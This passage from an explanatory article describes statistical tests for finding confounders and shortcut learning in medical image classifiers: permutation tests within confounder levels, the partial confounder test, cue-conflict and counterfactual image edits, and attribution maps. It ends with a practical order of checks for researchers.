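| A: 5 and 0; B: 0 and 5 | 0.008 | 1 | 1 |
| A: 4 and 1; B: 1 and 4 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.04 |
| A: 8 and 2; B: 2 and 8 | 0.023 | 1 | 0.0005 |

With ten patients and a partial association, the unrestricted test does not give a significant result either, because 52 of the 252 labellings match the machines at least as well as the true one does. With 20 patients and the same proportions, the result is significant. Adding patients therefore makes the unrestricted test more likely to detect the machine and gives the restricted test many more relabellings.

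If all the patients with the disease were scanned on one machine and all those without it on the other, permuting labels within each machine never changes the labelling, so the p-value is always 1. No other permutation can separate the effect of the disease from that of the machine, because any shuffle that breaks the labels' match with one also breaks their match with the other. The researchers need new images, for example from scanning the same ten patients on both machines.

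### Permuting within the levels of a confounder

In the example, the machine is a *confounder*. Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017), in *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, define a confounder as a variable that affects the images and is associated with the label differently in the sample than in the population where the model will be used. A variable can therefore be a confounder for one intended use and not for another.

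In one experiment, researchers predicted people's scores on a 30-point dementia test from brain scans. They drew training samples of 100 people in which men tended to have higher scores, and tested the models on people whose scores were unrelated to sex. To compute the p-value, they shuffled scores only among people of the same sex, in both the training and test data, and retrained the models. Men in the training samples still had higher scores after every shuffle, so recognising sex could help a model as much as it had before.

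The test used 500 labellings, including the true one, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.002. All the models did better than chance, both in this experiment and in a second one, where they predicted age and the hospital was the confounder. The scans therefore contained information about the score beyond what they revealed about sex, and about age beyond what they revealed about the hospital.

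The test assumes that if the images carry no further information about the label, labels are exchangeable within each level of the confounder, such as among all patients scanned on machine A. Another confounder can break this assumption. If the sick patients on machine A are older than the healthy ones, a network can use signs of age and still get a small p-value. Permuting within combinations of machine and age band helps, but it leaves fewer possible relabellings, and some association with age remains within each band.

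A model can pass this test and still use the confounder. In the dementia experiment, training on the biased samples shifted the standard model's errors in the direction of the bias. Its predictions became better for women relative to men among people with low scores, and better for men relative to women among people with high scores. The model was also less accurate than the same type of model trained on unbiased samples.

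### Testing whether predictions depend on the confounder

Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, tests for this dependence directly with the *partial confounder test*. Its null hypothesis is

ŷ ⊥ c | y

where ŷ is the model's output, c is the confounder and y is the true label. In words: among people with the same diagnosis, the model's output does not depend on which machine scanned them. Here a small p-value is bad news, because it is evidence that the model is biased.

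The test first estimates how the confounder depends on the label. It then shuffles the confounder's values between people in a way that preserves this dependence, and measures how strongly each shuffled version correlates with the model's output. The p-value is the share of shuffles that correlate at least as strongly as the real values. The test requires no retraining of the model and no assumption about how the outputs are distributed.

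With a yes-or-no diagnosis, a simple version shuffles the machine names among the sick patients and, separately, among the healthy ones. In the example with four patients and one, this again gives 5 × 5 = 25 arrangements and a smallest p-value of 0.04. If machine and diagnosis coincide, only one arrangement is possible and the test cannot detect anything. Spisak lists "complete separation" as an assumption of the version for categories, but must mean its absence, since complete separation makes the underlying regression fail.

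The two restricted tests answer different questions:

| | Permuting labels within machines | Partial confounder test |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a small p-value | The images contain something useful beyond the machine. | The model's output varies with the machine, even among people with the same diagnosis. |
| Retraining | Once per relabelling | None |
| Main assumption | Labels are exchangeable among patients on the same machine. | The estimate of how the machine depends on the diagnosis is accurate. |

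A network that has learned both the disease and the machine can get a small p-value on both tests.

The partial confounder test should use predictions for patients who were not in the training set. A network that has memorised its training patients gives each of them the right diagnosis. Its output then does not vary with the machine once we know the diagnosis, so the test misses the bias. Each patient should also contribute a single score, such as the average over their images, because images of the same patient are not independent.

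A small p-value can occur without a shortcut if the label is coarse. For example, if machine A scanned the most severe cases, a good model may be more confident about sick patients scanned on A because their disease is easier to see. Where doctors have recorded severity, comparing patients with the same severity would rule out this explanation.

The test needs far more people than our example has. In Spisak's simulations with 1,000 people, it had at least 94% power to detect a confounder that explained about 4% of the variation in the outputs. With 100 people, the confounder had to explain about 12% for power to reach 75%.

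Spisak also used it to check methods for removing confounders. He trained a classifier for autism on measurements of brain activity from 866 people scanned at many centres. Its AUC was 0.71, and its outputs depended on both the centre and the person's head movement (p < 0.0001 for each). COMBAT, a standard method for evening out differences between centres, raised the AUC to 0.75, but the outputs still depended on the centre (p = 0.009). A higher AUC after correction therefore doesn't prove that the correction removed the confounding.

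Correcting for a confounder can even add it to the data. Researchers often use linear regression to subtract the confounder's estimated effect from each measurement. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) tried this on bank data in *Confound-leakage*, using the label itself as an extreme example of a confounder. The AUC of a decision tree rose from 0.75 to 0.98. When they shuffled the measurements before the subtraction, so that they contained no information about the label, the AUC still rose from 0.48 to 0.99. The subtraction had left tiny traces of the label in the measurements, which were enough for the decision tree to predict it.

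If this happens with a real confounder, the correction alone can produce a small p-value in a permutation test with unrestricted relabellings. Permuting within the confounder's levels protects against this, because the relabelled runs can use the same traces.

### From a training procedure to one model

The permutation test retrains the network for every relabelling, so its p-value describes a training procedure applied to a dataset. A hospital may install a different network, such as one that developers later trained on all the data or adapted to local images. That network could rely more on a shortcut than the network in the test did.

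The p-value also does not measure how much the predictions depend on the cue. Suppose that in a large study the machine predicts the diagnosis for 80% of patients, and a network is right for 90%. The network may well have learned something about the disease, and permuting within machines may give a very small p-value. But the network could reach 90% by getting every typical patient right and only half of those whose diagnosis is unusual for their machine, which is no better than chance for that group.

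Researchers can check this by computing accuracy separately for the exceptions, as Achara and colleagues did with men and women. A gap is a warning sign, but *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) points out that it can have other causes. For example, sick patients on machine B may have a milder form of the disease. Changing the shortcut in the images while keeping everything else the same gives stronger evidence.

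### Images in which the cue and the shortcut conflict

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, June 2026) gives a detailed example. The researchers assigned a faint texture to each of the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and laid a texture over every photograph. They varied how often the texture matched the object in the training images, from 10% (chance) to 100%.

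They tested each classifier on four kinds of image:

- **Matched:** the texture goes with the object as often as it did in training.
- **Conflict:** the texture belongs to a different kind of object.
- **Texture removed:** the object remains, without the added texture.
- **Object suppressed:** the texture remains, but the object is barely visible.

*Conflict accuracy* is the share of conflict images that the classifier labels with the object's class, and the *texture-choice rate* is the share that it labels with the texture's class. When there are ten classes, the classifier can also choose a class that matches neither. With only two, the rates add up to 100%, so a conflict accuracy below 50% means the classifier follows the shortcut more often than the cue.

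The table gives averages over seven image feature extractors, which the researchers kept fixed while they trained a small classifier on top.

| Texture matches object in training | Accuracy, matched | Accuracy, conflict | Texture choice, conflict | Accuracy, texture removed | Texture choice, object suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% | 10.7% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 65.7% | 35.8% |
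| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% | 48.0% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% | 83.7% |

Accuracy on matched images rose steadily as the classifiers relied more on texture, so anyone choosing by that measure alone would pick the worst classifier.

The row for 75% shows why it helps to run more than one test. Without the texture, these classifiers recognised objects almost as well as those trained with chance-level textures (62.7% against 65.9%), so they had learned what the objects look like. But when the texture matched a different class from the object, they predicted the texture's class 29.3% of the time. Removing a shortcut shows how well a classifier can do without it, but a conflict test is needed to show which feature it uses when both are present.

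Results from images with the object suppressed are harder to interpret. Such an image contains little besides the texture, so a classifier may name the texture's class only because it has no other cue. A low rate of naming that class is therefore more informative than a high one. The 10.7% in the first row is close to the 10% expected from guessing.

Two classifiers with similar accuracy on matched images can perform very differently on conflict images. One vision transformer, trained with 50% matching textures, scored 89.4% on matched images and 72.5% on conflict images. Another, trained on degraded images whose textures always matched, scored 89.1% on matched images but only 3.7% on conflict images.

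Conflict accuracy also depends on the strength of the texture. For classifiers trained with textures that always matched, it was 28.2% with the faintest texture and 7.8% with the strongest. A report of such a test should therefore state how visible the shortcut was. The textures were artificial, so the percentages do not carry over to scanners or hospitals.

Park and colleagues also trained whole networks in two stages. In the first, textures matched the object only at chance level, and the networks ended with a conflict accuracy of 30.5% and a texture choice of 6.8%. They were then trained further on images whose textures strongly predicted the object. After one pass, conflict accuracy fell to 4.7% and texture choice rose to 82.7%. After 48 passes, the networks chose the texture every time. A hospital that adapts a network to its own images therefore needs to test the adapted version, even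 if the original did well.

### Removing a pacemaker and adding a watermark

Medical images in which the genuine cue and the shortcut conflict may be rare, but software can sometimes create them. Weng and colleagues tested networks trained to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. Patients with heart disease often have a pacemaker, which a network can use as a shortcut. The researchers used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to add pacemakers to the X-rays or remove them.

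In one training set, every patient with an enlarged heart had a pacemaker. A network trained on it had an AUC of 0.98 on similar images, but only 0.58 on a test set in which pacemakers and enlarged hearts were unrelated. Removing the pacemaker lowered the network's confidence in an enlarged heart by 0.40 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding one raised it by 0.26.

Editing an image can alter more than the pacemaker, so the researchers trained a comparison network on balanced data, where a pacemaker gave no information about the heart. The edits still changed this network's confidence by an average absolute value of 0.12, although the increases and decreases almost cancelled out. The average absolute change for the biased network was 0.36. A change of 0.12 on its own would therefore be weak evidence of a shortcut.

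The image generator may also have learned the association between pacemakers and heart disease. It might then shrink the heart when it removes the pacemaker, and the network's output would change because of a genuine cue, the smaller heart. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by limiting the edits to a small area and by training the part that guides them only on images of patients with the disease.

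Some shortcuts are much easier to add. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) noticed that many training pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, had a watermark in Chinese characters. When they put a similar watermark on all the test images, a standard network's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. None of the original test pictures of cartons had a watermark, so the ordinary test could not show that the network used it.

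Li and colleagues also found that methods for reducing one shortcut often made networks rely more on another. After fixing a shortcut, researchers should therefore repeat the tests for all the others they suspect.

### Finding where the shortcut is

Conflict and removal tests require a suspected shortcut that researchers can see and change. Signs of a patient's sex in a chest X-ray, however, may be spread over the whole image. For such cases, Achara and colleagues developed OSCAR, which compares three networks: the one being tested, one trained to detect the same disease on data balanced by sex, and one trained to recognise sex.

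For each network and test image, they compute an *attribution map*, an estimate of how much each part of the image contributed to the output. They divide the maps into regions, rank the regions by importance, and take each region's median rank over all test images. They then use the balanced network's ranks to predict those of the other two networks, and correlate the two sets of prediction errors. A high correlation means that the network being tested relies on the same regions as the one that recognises sex, beyond what the disease would explain.

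When the chest X-rays included 25 exceptions in each class (men with an effusion and women without one), the correlation was 0.91 for one type of network and 0.79 for another. It fell towards zero as the researchers added more of these exceptions, which is good evidence that the correlation depends on the shortcut.

The p-values for these correlations are less convincing because they are probably too small. Achara and colleagues obtained them by shuffling the regions as if they were interchangeable, but neighbouring regions usually have similar importance, partly because the standard method produces a coarse map and then enlarges it. Shuffling single regions doesn't account for this similarity, just as shuffling single images doesn't account for many of them coming from the same patient.

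Their results also show that a network can contain information without using it. A simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the biased network's internal features with an AUC of 0.924, and from the balanced network's features with an AUC of 0.909, although the balanced network was much more accurate in its worst group. So even if a network's features identify the patient or the hospital, its diagnoses may not depend on that information.

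To check the maps, the researchers reduced the influence of the regions linked to the shortcut. In photographs of faces, where gender was a shortcut for hair colour, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 21% to 75% for one network. On the chest X-rays, it rose only from 26% to 30% for the same type of network, and fell slightly for the other type. The maps seem to help most when the shortcut is confined to one area.

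OSCAR requires images aligned so that a region shows roughly the same part of the body in each. It also needs the balanced network as a reference, and nobody can train one if every sick patient is a woman and every healthy patient is a man.

### Testing at new hospitals

A test set from the same source as the training set measures only how well the model works at that source, as *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (2024) points out. Images from a new hospital can expose shortcuts that nobody suspected, which the tests for a named confounder cannot do.

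But good results at one new hospital do not rule out a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues warn that external data alone cannot establish that a model relies on signs of the disease. If both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed, with the beam coming from the front, a network can use the beam's direction at either hospital. The new hospital should therefore differ from the old one in the features researchers suspect are shortcuts, such as the make of scanner or the way patients are selected.

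Poor results can also occur because the new patients have a milder disease or because the scanner produces images too different for the network to interpret. A conflict test on the new images can help tell these explanations apart.

### A practical order

The cheapest checks come first, since some of them can show that the later ones are pointless:

1. Before training, compare the labels with every recorded variable, such as machine, hospital, date, age and sex. If one of them coincides completely with the label, collect more images before going any further.
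2. Test the classifier on patients it has not seen, and run the permutation test within the levels of the most worrying confounder. Work out the smallest attainable p-value first.
3. Take the model that the hospital will actually use. Compute its accuracy for patients whose diagnosis is unusual for their machine or hospital, and run the partial confounder test on its predictions for unseen patients.
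4. Remove, add or reverse each suspected shortcut in the images, and measure how the predictions change. Include a model trained on balanced data as a comparison, if the data allow it.
5. If the model seems biased but the source is unclear, use attribution maps to find candidate regions, then alter those regions to check.
6. Test the model at several new hospitals, and repeat steps 3 and 4 whenever developers retrain or adapt it.
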